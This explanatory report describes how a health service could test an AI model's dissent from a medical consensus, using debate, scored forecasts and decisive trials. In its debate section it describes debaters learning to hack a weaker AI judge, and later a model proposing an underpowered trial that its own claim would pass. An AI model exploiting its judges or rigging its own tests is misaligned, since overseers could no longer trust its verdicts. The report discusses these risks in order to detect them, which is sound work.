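To test whether debate helps people recognise a correct dissent, researchers would need cases in which they know the truth, the judges don't, and the experts are sometimes wrong. The models may have read how old scientific mistakes were corrected, so instead of using those cases, researchers could invent 200 drugs and simulate trials of each. They would then write papers and a treatment guideline for each drug based on the simulated results. The guidelines would be right for 100 drugs and wrong for the other 100 because of a planted fault, such as a large trial in which the untreated patients were sicker from the start.

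One AI would argue for each guideline and another against it, and people with no medical training would judge. A second group of judges would see only a consultant arguing against the guideline, and a third would see only the papers. The researchers would tell half of each group which side the experts supported, to see how much knowing this alone affects the verdict.

Overall accuracy would not be enough to judge the results. Suppose people accept 60 of the 100 correct dissents and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. A correct dissent is then three times as likely to win as a wrong one, so winning is evidence that a dissent is correct. If people accept 20 of each, winning is no evidence that a dissent is correct, yet they would still score 80% on a test in which the experts were always right.

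### Setting up a debate

The health service should make sure the consensus has a strong defender. Studies cited by both Carro and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, so the model that rejected the heart drug may defend it badly. A better choice is a model that supports the guideline when asked in a new session. The cardiologists should be able to give this model evidence and correct its arguments before the judges read them.

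Using the same model on both sides, as Rahman and Carro did, prevents one side from winning because it has the more skilful debater. But two copies may share a blind spot that neither will point out. Models from different companies are less likely to have all the same blind spots, though one may be better at arguing. The service can check for this by running the debate twice, with the models swapping sides the second time. If the same model wins both times, the judges are responding to the debater rather than the evidence.

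Short turns reduce the advantage of writing more, and the 100-word limit that Carro and colleagues used seems reasonable. Debaters should quote a passage for every factual claim, and someone should check the quotations before the judges vote. Both debaters should write each round at the same time, because judges may favour whoever speaks last.

Several people should judge separately and vote. If five people are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. People who tend to defer to experts could easily be right less than half the time in cases where the AI is right to disagree. The service should first test its judges on cases with known answers, including some in which a planted error has made the official view wrong.

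Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking. In a 2026 experiment cited by Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI as the judge. The training improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. The table lists some warning signs.

| Warning sign | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| One model wins on either side | Swap the sides and run the debate again |
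| The verdict depends on style | Rewrite both cases as plain lists of claims and show them to new judges |
| Judges become more confident but no more accurate | Mix in questions with known answers |
| Judges can't say what decided the matter | Ask each judge to name the decisive point before voting |
| The decisive claim first appears in the last round | Give the other side one more reply |

### A debate about the heart drug

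Suppose the model that rejected the drug argues against it, and another company's model argues for it. They soon agree that the five smaller trials are inconclusive and that the untreated patients in the largest trial were sicker than the treated ones. They still disagree about how many deaths this difference in health explains.

In that trial, about 25 more patients per 1,000 died in the untreated group than in the treated group. Both models accept that age differences account for 10 of these deaths. The critic attributes the other 15 to mild kidney disease, which affected 150 more patients per 1,000 in the untreated group. The critic assumes that the disease raises the risk of dying within five years by 10 percentage points, so 150 more cases would lead to 15 more deaths (150 × 0.10). The defender objects that the 10-point figure comes from a study of patients with severe kidney disease,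 and argues that mild disease hardly raises the risk.

The judges now need to know how much mild kidney disease raises the risk of death in heart patients, which is a much smaller question than whether the drug works. Researchers with access to a national patient register could estimate that in weeks.

If the answer is 4 percentage points, kidney disease explains 150 × 0.04 = 6 of the deaths. Age and kidney disease together explain 16 of the 25, which leaves 9 per 1,000. The critic was wrong that poorer health explains the whole gap, but the largest trial gives much less support to the defender's figure of 20 lives saved per 1,000. The trial's margin of error is about 13 per 1,000, so the remaining 9 could be a real benefit or chance.

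## Asking for predictions that can be scored

The debate over the heart drug was ultimately about how much mild kidney disease raises the risk of death, and a patient register could show that within weeks. Both sides could write down their predictions beforehand, and a checker who knows no cardiology could then see which was closer.

### Turning a dissent into predictions

A resolvable prediction is a forecast with a date and a rule that settles whether it came true. "The drug prevents no deaths" is not one, because it gives no date and no source for the answer. The health service can derive resolvable predictions from it in five steps:

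1. Ask the model and the cardiologists separately what they expect to observe over the next year or two.
2. Keep the observations on which their answers differ.
3. For each one, fix the date, the threshold, the source of the answer and what happens if that source never appears.
4. Record a probability from each side before either sees the other's, and give the list to someone outside the dispute.
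5. Score every forecast when its date arrives.

The service can ask ten cardiologists separately and use the median of their answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, combines its forecasters' predictions on yes-or-no questions this way.

Suppose another trial of the drug, with 4,000 patients in each half, will report in June 2028. One prediction is that the treated half will have at least 10 fewer deaths per 1,000. If the drug saves 20 lives per 1,000, a trial of this size would show such a difference about 94% of the time. If the drug does nothing, chance would produce one about 7% of the time. Suppose the cardiologists are 90% sure that the drug works, and the model, after correcting its inconsistent numbers, gives it a 20% chance. Their forecasts should then be:

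Cardiologists: 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.07 ≈ 0.85

Model: 0.20 × 0.94 + 0.80 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

If the model forecasts 60% instead, its prediction doesn't match its dissent, and the service should ask why.

AI models rarely make their claims this specific unless someone asks. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI research agents fill in a card with six fields: the direction of the effect, its size, something to observe along the way, the conditions under which the effect should appear, a result that would refute the claim, and what would happen otherwise. None of 60 ordinary proposals covered all six, but 59 of 60 written with the card did. The card made the claims easier to test but no more accurate. The agents predicted the direction correctly 58% of the time with the card and 60% without it.

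### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the new trial doesn't show at least 10 fewer deaths per 1,000, the cardiologists' 85% scores 0.85² ≈ 0.72 and the model's 24% scores 0.24² ≈ 0.06.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. The cardiologists gave a shortfall a 15% probability, for a score of ln 0.15 ≈ −1.90, and the model gave it 76%, for a score of ln 0.76 ≈ −0.27.

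Both are proper scoring rules, which means that stating one's real belief gives the best expected score. Suppose a model believes that an event has a 70% chance and states the probability p. Its expected Brier score is:

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

If an AI believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability p, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which is lowest when p is 0.7. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30, and hedging to 50% raises it to 0.25. The expected logarithmic score, 0.7 × ln p + 0.3 × ln(1 − p), is highest at the same point.

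Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a model whose actual estimate was 70% would get an average penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% and only 0.30 for forecasting 100%, so it would do better by exaggerating. A checker wary of persuasive models should want a rule that doesn't reward overstated confidence.

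The two scores differ most on extreme forecasts. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. A checker who uses the logarithmic score can avoid this by limiting forecasts to between 1% and 99%.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts by the company's superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, with prices on the betting market Polymarket for 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against Polymarket's 0.101 (lower is better). Alaska's race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have the better score whoever won it. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%.

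### How many questions it takes

The logarithmic score shows how much evidence each result provides. Iowa's result was 0.52/0.43 ≈ 1.2 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under Polymarket's, so it multiplies the odds that the superforecasters' forecasts were better by 1.2. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two logarithmic scores, so a checker can add these differences across independent questions to get the total evidence in log odds.

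Suppose the model gives a series of events a 70% chance each and the experts give them 40%. If the model is right, the events happen 70% of the time, and each question adds on average:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.392 − 0.208 = 0.184

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the checker needs about 3.0/0.184 ≈ 16 questions. The number rises steeply as the two sides' predictions get closer.

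| Model's forecast | Experts' forecast | Average gain in log odds per question | Questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.37 | 8 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.18 | 16 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | 150 |
| 55% | 50% | 0.0050 | 600 |

Halving a small gap between two predicted probabilities roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to tell which is right. Settling a disagreement of 55% against 50% this way would take 600 independent questions, and no health service will find that many about one drug.

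Sixteen questions is also only an average. Even if the model is right, after 16 questions it has about a 45% chance of reaching 20 to 1 and a 7% chance of results that favour the experts. With 30 questions, its chance of reaching 20 to 1 rises to about 84%.

The odds only compare the two sets of forecasts with each other. If the events happen 55% of the time, about halfway between the two forecasts, the odds won't strongly favor either side, however many questions the checker asks. So the checker should also look at how often the events the model put at 70% happened.

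### AI against professional forecasters

AI systems now forecast current events about as well as the best people. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots built on language models answer some of the same questions as professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

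In the summer, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. Adding weaker bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

In the spring tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, their margins were often larger. A checker who counted only wins would have greatly underestimated how close the contest was.

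Open contests have had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, with a person second. According to AFP, AI systems finished first and second.

ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, also suggests that the two are roughly equal. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

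Some AI systems may also have been copying people. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and *The copier line* finds that 442 of its 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that if an AI is anchored to market prices, its forecasts will move whenever the market does, even if the market is overreacting. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer.

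Metaculus reduced this problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A checker should also hide the cardiologists' forecasts from the model, since copied forecasts can't show that the model predicts better than the cardiologists.

Even a good record in these tournaments is limited evidence about whether an AI is right to disagree with scientific consensus. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. The professionals are skilled general forecasters, not specialists defending their field's consensus.

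### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts are closer to a real dispute between an AI and specialists, and they can be checked within days. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, the company's model predicted three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead.

The model has also done well on storms that had not yet happened. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, the model's forecasts of where storms would go were better than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally good at forecasting storm strength.

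In October, traditional physics-based models favoured a landfall for Hurricane Isaias near Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI models pointed farther east (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). The storm came ashore at Destin, Florida. Three days before landfall, DeepMind's model had predicted the time to within a few hours, while two leading sets of physics-based forecasts put it at least a day too late.

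People could see that the AI was right without following its reasoning. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes a hurricane researcher who is uneasy about not knowing why the model gets the right answer. It also notes that the official forecast, which blends several models, predicted the strength of the storm Isaias more accurately than DeepMind's did. A checker should therefore keep separate scores for different kinds of question, even within one field.

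The AI influences the official forecasts. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that the center moved its predicted track towards the AI's two days before landfall. This would make the AI's advantage over the specialists look smaller than it is. But Lowry explains that the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady for people planning an evacuation, so part of the AI's advantage may reflect different aims.

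Most scientific disputes offer fewer past cases to learn from, and fewer chances to test a prediction, than hurricanes do. DeepMind's model learned from nearly 5,000 past storms and is tested again by each new one, while cardiologists may wait years for the next large trial of a drug. The model is also specialised for weather, so its success is weak evidence that a language model can forecast medical research.

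### Forecasting scientific advances

A model that explains science well can still be bad at predicting it. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions. The questions are of four kinds and are based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines. The main results cover advances after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The table shows how GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, did on the questions about those advances.

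| Task | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an advance will happen by a given date | 49.1% correct | 50% by guessing, 57% by always answering no |
| Pick the approach that will achieve it from four options | 79.2% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Propose an approach | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the approach that worked |
| Predict the month when it will become public | Median error of 6.5 months too late | Median errors of 4 to 26 months too late across the six models |

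All six models scored close to chance, from 45% to 53%, when predicting whether an advance would happen, and all were overconfident. Giving them more information from before the cutoff helped, but much of the gap remained.

One pair of questions concerned painkillers that act on opioid receptors. GPT-5.4 gave a low probability to a finding that researchers later published, and judged an altered version, which CUSP counts as false, more likely than not to be true. This suggests that a model could plausibly explain why the heart drug's trials misled everyone and still be unable to tell whether they had.

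CUSP may underestimate what models can do, though. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on whether advances from before its cutoff would happen, even though it had probably read about some of them. The low scores may therefore be partly due to the questions, which describe very specific findings and slightly altered versions of them. OpenAI has also released stronger models since.

Wu and colleagues compared how well people and GPT-4o predicted whether each of 100 advances in AI would happen. Given the same information, people were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%. GPT-4o was the oldest of the three OpenAI models in the study, and some people may have half-remembered the events, although they were told to skip any they recognised.

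Predicting the result of a planned experiment is closer to what the health service needs, but the evidence that models can do this is mixed. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts were right about 80% of the time when they considered a prediction feasible and about 5% when they didn't. The confidence of the models tested was a poor guide to when to believe them. However, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a 2026 Nature paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which concludes that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

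Training can also improve forecasting. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models that learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. One improved from 20% to 77%, and the trained models could beat much larger ones without that training. A checker therefore needs a model's record in a given field before assuming it forecasts well or badly there.

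### How a good record can mislead

The easiest way to build an impressive record is to predict things that everyone expects. So before anyone knows the answers, the service should drop any question on which the two sides' predictions differ by less than about 20 percentage points.

Vague wording lets a forecaster claim success whatever happens. "The new trial will disappoint" could mean a small benefit, no benefit or more side effects. To test the wording, the service can invent several possible results and ask two people who haven't seen the forecasts how each would settle the question. If they disagree, the wording needs more work.

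A model that picks its own questions can stick to those it finds easy, or those on which the experts have been careless. Each side should propose half of the questions, and an outsider should draw the final set at random. The questions should also be about events that haven't happened yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models were all correct and more than 95% confident on 27% of 568 questions, which the paper treats as a sign that they may already have known the answers.

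Questions that depend on the same event provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster that picks one winner of a presidential election and bases all its political forecasts on that guess. It does very badly half the time and very well the other half, so it is more likely to top a ranking than an honest forecaster is. The Senate races may have had a milder version of this problem. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democrats a higher chance of winning than Polymarket did, and the Democrats won, but one national swing could explain all four results.

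Two trials of the heart drug are related in the same way, because both depend on whether it works. To count this shared evidence only once, the service should ask for the forecast of the second trial after the first has reported. The two scores then combine correctly, because the probability of both results is P(A) × P(B given A), where A is the first trial's result and B is the second's. The service should also ask about many unrelated drugs to find out whether the model generally reasons better than specialists.

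Some outcomes are decades away. The service can look for earlier signs, such as a change in blood pressure that should come before a change in deaths, but the early sign may not predict the final outcome. Success on short-range questions may also not carry over to long-range ones. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests training models only on old data, so that they can make long-range forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

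Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. If a health service announces that flu admissions will peak in January, more people may get vaccinated in December and the peak may never come. The service can keep forecasts sealed until they resolve, or ask about things that nobody can influence any more, such as the contents of a dataset that researchers have collected but not yet analysed. Sealing a warning can do harm, because people need to hear about a hurricane before it arrives.

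Finally, a model can be right for the wrong reason. It might predict that a drug trial will find no benefit because of kidney disease, when the real cause is that half the patients stopped taking the drug. Ning and colleagues developed a test for this. An AI forecasts an experiment's result from a plain description, then with the explanation being tested added, and then with an explanation from another case in its place. If the explanation contains real insight, the forecasts made with it should be more accurate than the others.

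Ning and colleagues could not confirm that AI-written explanations improved forecasts across 336 planned computing experiments. In one part of the study, repeated forecasts moved 64.5% closer together with the right explanation and 59.1% closer with a borrowed one, but accuracy hardly changed. The test can detect a useful explanation, because an explanation the researchers wrote about a known mechanism reduced the average error by 2.6 percentage points.

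The health service could run the same comparison on drug trials whose results are due soon. If another model forecasts them no better after reading the dissenting model's arguments, the service may still trust the dissenting model's forecasts but should not rely on its explanations.

### Six predictions about the heart drug

The first three predictions in the table are useful and the last three are not. All the probabilities are invented.

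| Prediction | Model | Cardiologists | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial reporting in June 2028 will show at least 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 in the treated half | 24% | 85% | Wide disagreement, with a fixed date and threshold |
| By March 2027, the register study will find that mild kidney disease raises heart patients' five-year risk of death by at least 7 percentage points | 75% | 20% | Resolves quickly and tests the model's explanation |
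| Two finished but unpublished trials, with 3,000 patients in each half between them, will post death counts by June 2027 that show a benefit of less than 10 per 1,000 | 74% | 17% | Nobody can change the results now; void if the counts don't appear |
| Doubts about the drug will grow | 90% | 30% | No date, and no way to measure doubt |
| At least 50 per 1,000 untreated patients in the new trial will die within five years | 99% | 99% | Both sides expect it |
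| The next guideline will still recommend the drug | 80% | 95% | The cardiologists write the guideline, so they decide the outcome |

If the register study puts the added risk at 4 percentage points, the second prediction fails. The cardiologists had given that result a probability of 80% and the model had given it 25%, so the odds shift towards the cardiologists by a factor of 0.80/0.25, or about 3. Both sides should then forecast the trials again, because the result weakens the model's case that the trials will show no benefit.

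## Designing an experiment that separates the two views

The health service is lucky that a new trial of the heart drug will report in June 2028. For many dissents, no study under way could settle the matter, so someone has to design one. To see how, suppose the 2028 trial did not exist.

A decisive experiment is one where the consensus and the dissent predict clearly different results. Before it starts, each side should commit to a result that would change its conclusion. Otherwise, a trial that finds 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 may not settle the dispute, because the cardiologists can call that a benefit while the model attributes it to chance.

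### How large the trial must be

The cardiologists believe that the drug cuts deaths within five years from 10% to 8%, and the model believes that they stay at 10%. Researchers often plan a trial to have 90% power, meaning that if the expected benefit is real, they have a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. At the usual 5% level, a useless drug would produce a significant difference, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. The number of patients needed in each half is:

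n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 4,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.28 from the 90% power. The middle bracket measures how much the death rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the expected benefit, halving that benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Telling a 10% death rate from a 9% one takes about 18,000 patients in each half of the trial.

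With 4,300 in each half, the two sides could agree on these rules:

| Difference in deaths per 1,000 | Chance if the drug saves 20 | Chance if it saves nobody | What the sides agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 13 fewer with the drug | 89% | 3% | The model's claim fails |
| 8 to 12 fewer | 9% | 10% | Neither side has to move |
| At most 7 fewer, or more deaths | 2% | 88% | The guideline's figure of 20 fails |

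The trial separates these two views well, but both could be wrong. If the drug saves 10 lives per 1,000, the result would go against the model about 35% of the time and against the cardiologists equally often. The debate over kidney disease left open a benefit of 9 per 1,000, so the service should take this possibility seriously. It could pay for a larger trial, or at least not treat evidence against one view as proof of the other.

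### Measuring what an experiment is worth

Expected information gain is the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. If someone gives a claim the probability p, their uncertainty in bits is:

U(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when they are certain. Suppose the health service thinks that the drug is equally likely to save 20 lives per 1,000 or none. The results in the table then have probabilities of 46%, 9% and 45%. They would change the service's belief that the drug works to 97%, 48% and 2%, leaving 0.19, 1.00 and 0.16 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is:

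1 − (0.46 × 0.19 + 0.09 × 1.00 + 0.45 × 0.16) ≈ 0.75 bits

A trial with 500 patients in each group, judged by the same statistical standard, would yield only about 0.1 bits of information. If costs are proportional to the number of patients, it would cost about a ninth as much as the large trial and yield slightly more information per pound. But nearly 80% of the time, the result wouldn't require either side to change its view.

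The expected gain also depends on whose probabilities are used. For the large trial, it is 0.33 bits using the cardiologists' 90% probability that the drug works, and 0.52 bits using the model's 20%. People who are confident of an answer see less point in testing it, so the service should use its own probabilities. It must also consider the stakes, because a bit of information about a drug that millions take is worth more than a bit about one that hardly anyone takes.

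### Blaming an assumption

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with many auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but they rarely know which.

Suppose the trial finds only 5 fewer deaths per 1,000. The cardiologists could reply that many patients in the treated half didn't take the drug, and they might be right. If 30% of that half never took it, and 10% of the other half got it from their own doctors, a drug that saves 20 lives per 1,000 would show a benefit of 20 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 12 per 1,000. The trial would then need about 12,000 patients in each half. If the drug did well, the model could produce the same objection it did to the largest of the old trials, that the treated patients were healthier from the start.

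Both sides can limit such excuses by listing their assumptions beforehand, with a check and a threshold for each. For example, they could agree that at least 90% of the treated half must collect their tablets, that the two halves must be similar in age and kidney function at enrolment, and that deaths will be counted from a national register. If any check fails, the trial doesn't count against either side, but if they all pass, neither side can dismiss the result by disputing those assumptions.

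Someone can still object by pointing to an assumption that nobody listed. The service should treat the objection as a new claim that needs its own test, and give it less weight if the person thought of it only after seeing the result.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral arbiter. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation (2024), all sides in projects on rival theories of consciousness must also preregister their hypotheses, or publish them before the study.

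Adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side conceding. Kahneman said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "People don't change their minds." For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of these projects. Asked whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers the researchers classified as complicated. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their adversary had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

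Stubbornness may not be the only reason. An arbiter of several projects thought none of the results justified a complete change of mind, because both sides had been exaggerating. Another scholar recalled a variable the team should have measured but didn't, an example of Duhem's problem.

Most of the scholars found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, since everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. They are also self-reported, because nobody measured the scholars' beliefs before and after the work.

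A dispute between a model and a panel of experts differs in one important way. A model has no reputation to defend and may concede as soon as someone pushes back, so its concession is worth little. The cardiologists may never concede. The health service should therefore decide beforehand what it will do after each result, whatever the two sides say then. It could adapt the procedure like this:

1. Save the exact version of the model and its instructions, because the developer may replace it before the trial ends.
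2. Recruit some cardiologists who did not write the guideline. Isch and colleagues suggest including people who are less invested in a theory, and junior researchers.
3. Appoint an arbiter, such as a trial statistician, with no ties to the guideline committee, the drug's maker or the model's developer.
4. Have each side submit a design, its predictions and its assumptions in writing, within the same word limit.
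5. Ask the model for its commitments again in several new sessions, and settle any differences before the trial begins.
6. Publish the agreed design, the analysis and the service's planned response to each result.
7. Give the data to an analyst who doesn't know which half took the drug. One arbiter in the survey did something similar by analysing the results without knowing the conditions.

### Cheaper studies of the heart drug

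The service should reanalyze the largest old trial before considering a new one with 8,600 patients and five years of follow-up. The old trial's owners have records for each patient, and a statistician could use them to compare treated and untreated patients of the same age and kidney function. That might take a few months. If the treated patients still did much better, that would be evidence against the model's explanation. If the difference nearly vanished, the cardiologists would lose their main evidence. The comparison can't adjust for anything missing from the records, though, so a small remaining difference wouldn't be strong evidence for either view.

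The service could also look for hospitals that happened to adopt the guideline at different times. If some adopted it three years before others, the national register would show whether deaths fell there first. But hospitals that adopt guidelines early may also be better at other things, so the two sides would have to agree on how to allow for that.

If a new trial is necessary, it can enrol sicker patients so that it needs fewer of them. Suppose 20% of them die within five years without the drug, and the drug cuts deaths by the same proportion as the cardiologists claim for everyone, to 16%. The formula then gives about 1,900 patients in each half of the trial instead of 4,300. Both sides must accept the assumption that the proportion is the same, because a drug that helps moderately ill patients may do nothing for very ill ones.

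A blood pressure study would be even quicker, needing perhaps a few hundred patients for a few months. But it would settle the disagreement only if the model had predicted that the drug doesn't lower blood pressure. If the model and the experts both expect lower blood pressure but disagree about deaths, the result would probably provide almost no evidence about which is right.

### When withholding the drug is ethical

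If the cardiologists are right that the drug saves 2% of patients, and a trial withholds it from 4,300 people, about 86 of them will die as a result. Research ethicists commonly require clinical equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty among specialists about which treatment is better. A model's dissent doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because the specialists may remain sure.

Applied strictly, the requirement makes a mistaken consensus hard to correct. The more firmly experts believe in a treatment, the harder it is to run the trial that would show they are wrong, and in the meantime every patient takes a drug that may have side effects and no benefit. The cheaper studies could make a trial much easier to defend. If the old trial's records show that the benefit nearly disappears among comparable patients, some cardiologists should become uncertain for reasons they can check themselves.

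Some designs avoid withholding a recommended treatment. The service could enrol patients just outside the guideline, such as those slightly too old for it, since nobody currently recommends the drug for them. It could also compare two doses if the cardiologists disagree about which is right but expect one to save more lives than the other. If a trial does withhold the drug, patients need to know that most specialists recommend it, and an independent board should see the deaths as they occur and be able to stop the trial. If none of the simpler tests finds a problem with the old evidence, the service should not run the trial merely because a model's conclusion still differs from the specialists'.

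### How AI-proposed experiments have turned out

Laboratories have begun to test hypotheses from AI systems, and some have held up. One test comes close to a contest between an AI and an expert. A team led by Gary Peltz asked Co-Scientist, a Google system made up of several AI agents, for ways to treat liver fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that the system suggested drugs against three targets that affect how genes are switched on and off, and that Peltz chose two other targets from the literature.

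The team tested the AI's three choices and Peltz's two on human liver cells. According to Google DeepMind (2026), two of the AI's choices blocked fibrosis and neither of Peltz's did. PsyPost reports that the AI's third choice, a drug class called DNMT1 inhibitors, failed, and that one of these drugs was too toxic to study further. The AI's choices did better even though Peltz's targets had more published support.

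This is weak evidence that the AI has better judgement. If two of the five drugs work, a random split into groups of three and two would put both in the group of three 30% of the time. Experts also helped choose the AI's entries, selecting the three hypotheses from those the system had ranked highly, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A drug that works on liver cells in a dish may also fail in patients. Nature Asia notes that Co-Scientist's suggestions for treating leukaemia, which looked promising in cell lines, still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

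Another system, Robin, also helped to plan the experiments. FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* describes how Robin identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, adds that the system proposed follow-up experiments and interpreted the data. In both cases the AI suggested a new use for a drug rather than telling specialists that a treatment they already recommend doesn't work.

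The best measurement of how well models choose experiments is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts, from a group of 24, attempted each problem under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

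Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing had changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held. Models also depended on clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had known the rule. With only four problems, that drop could be due to chance.

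Scoring an answer in TasteVal typically took under ten minutes, so a model could learn from one experiment before designing the next, but a drug trial gives one answer after five years. The health service can reasonably ask a model to suggest designs, but a statistician should decide what counts as a significant result.

Ideas are now arriving faster than laboratories can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and concluded that AI is shifting the bottleneck in research towards physical experiments and validation. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% of those surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey used online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. Even so, a test of a dissent about the heart drug will have to compete with tests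 of many other ideas for money and patients. One way to rank them is by expected information gain per pound.

### Who checks the design

A model that designs the test of its own claim can choose one that the claim would probably pass even if it were false. Suppose the model that rejected the heart drug proposes a trial with 500 patients in each group and predicts "no statistically significant benefit". Even if the drug saves 20 lives per 1,000, a trial that small would find no significant benefit about 80% of the time. The model may simply have copied the size of earlier trials, with no intent to cheat.

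Experts can also favor a test that suits their own view. The cardiologists might propose measuring blood pressure, which the drug may lower without saving anyone. One arbiter told Isch and colleagues that if the two teams had not constrained each other, they could have made very different choices and reached confident, contradictory results.

A statistician can check whether a design favours one view before any patient enrols, by simulating 1,000 trials in which the drug saves 20 lives per 1,000 patients and 1,000 in which it saves nobody, then running the planned analysis on all of them. With 4,300 patients in each group, the model's claim should fail in about 890 of the trials where the drug works and about 30 of those where it doesn't. With the small trial's design, the analysis would find "no significant benefit" in about 800 of the trials where the drug works and 975 of those where it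 doesn't, so the model's prediction would succeed nearly as often when the model is wrong as when it is right.

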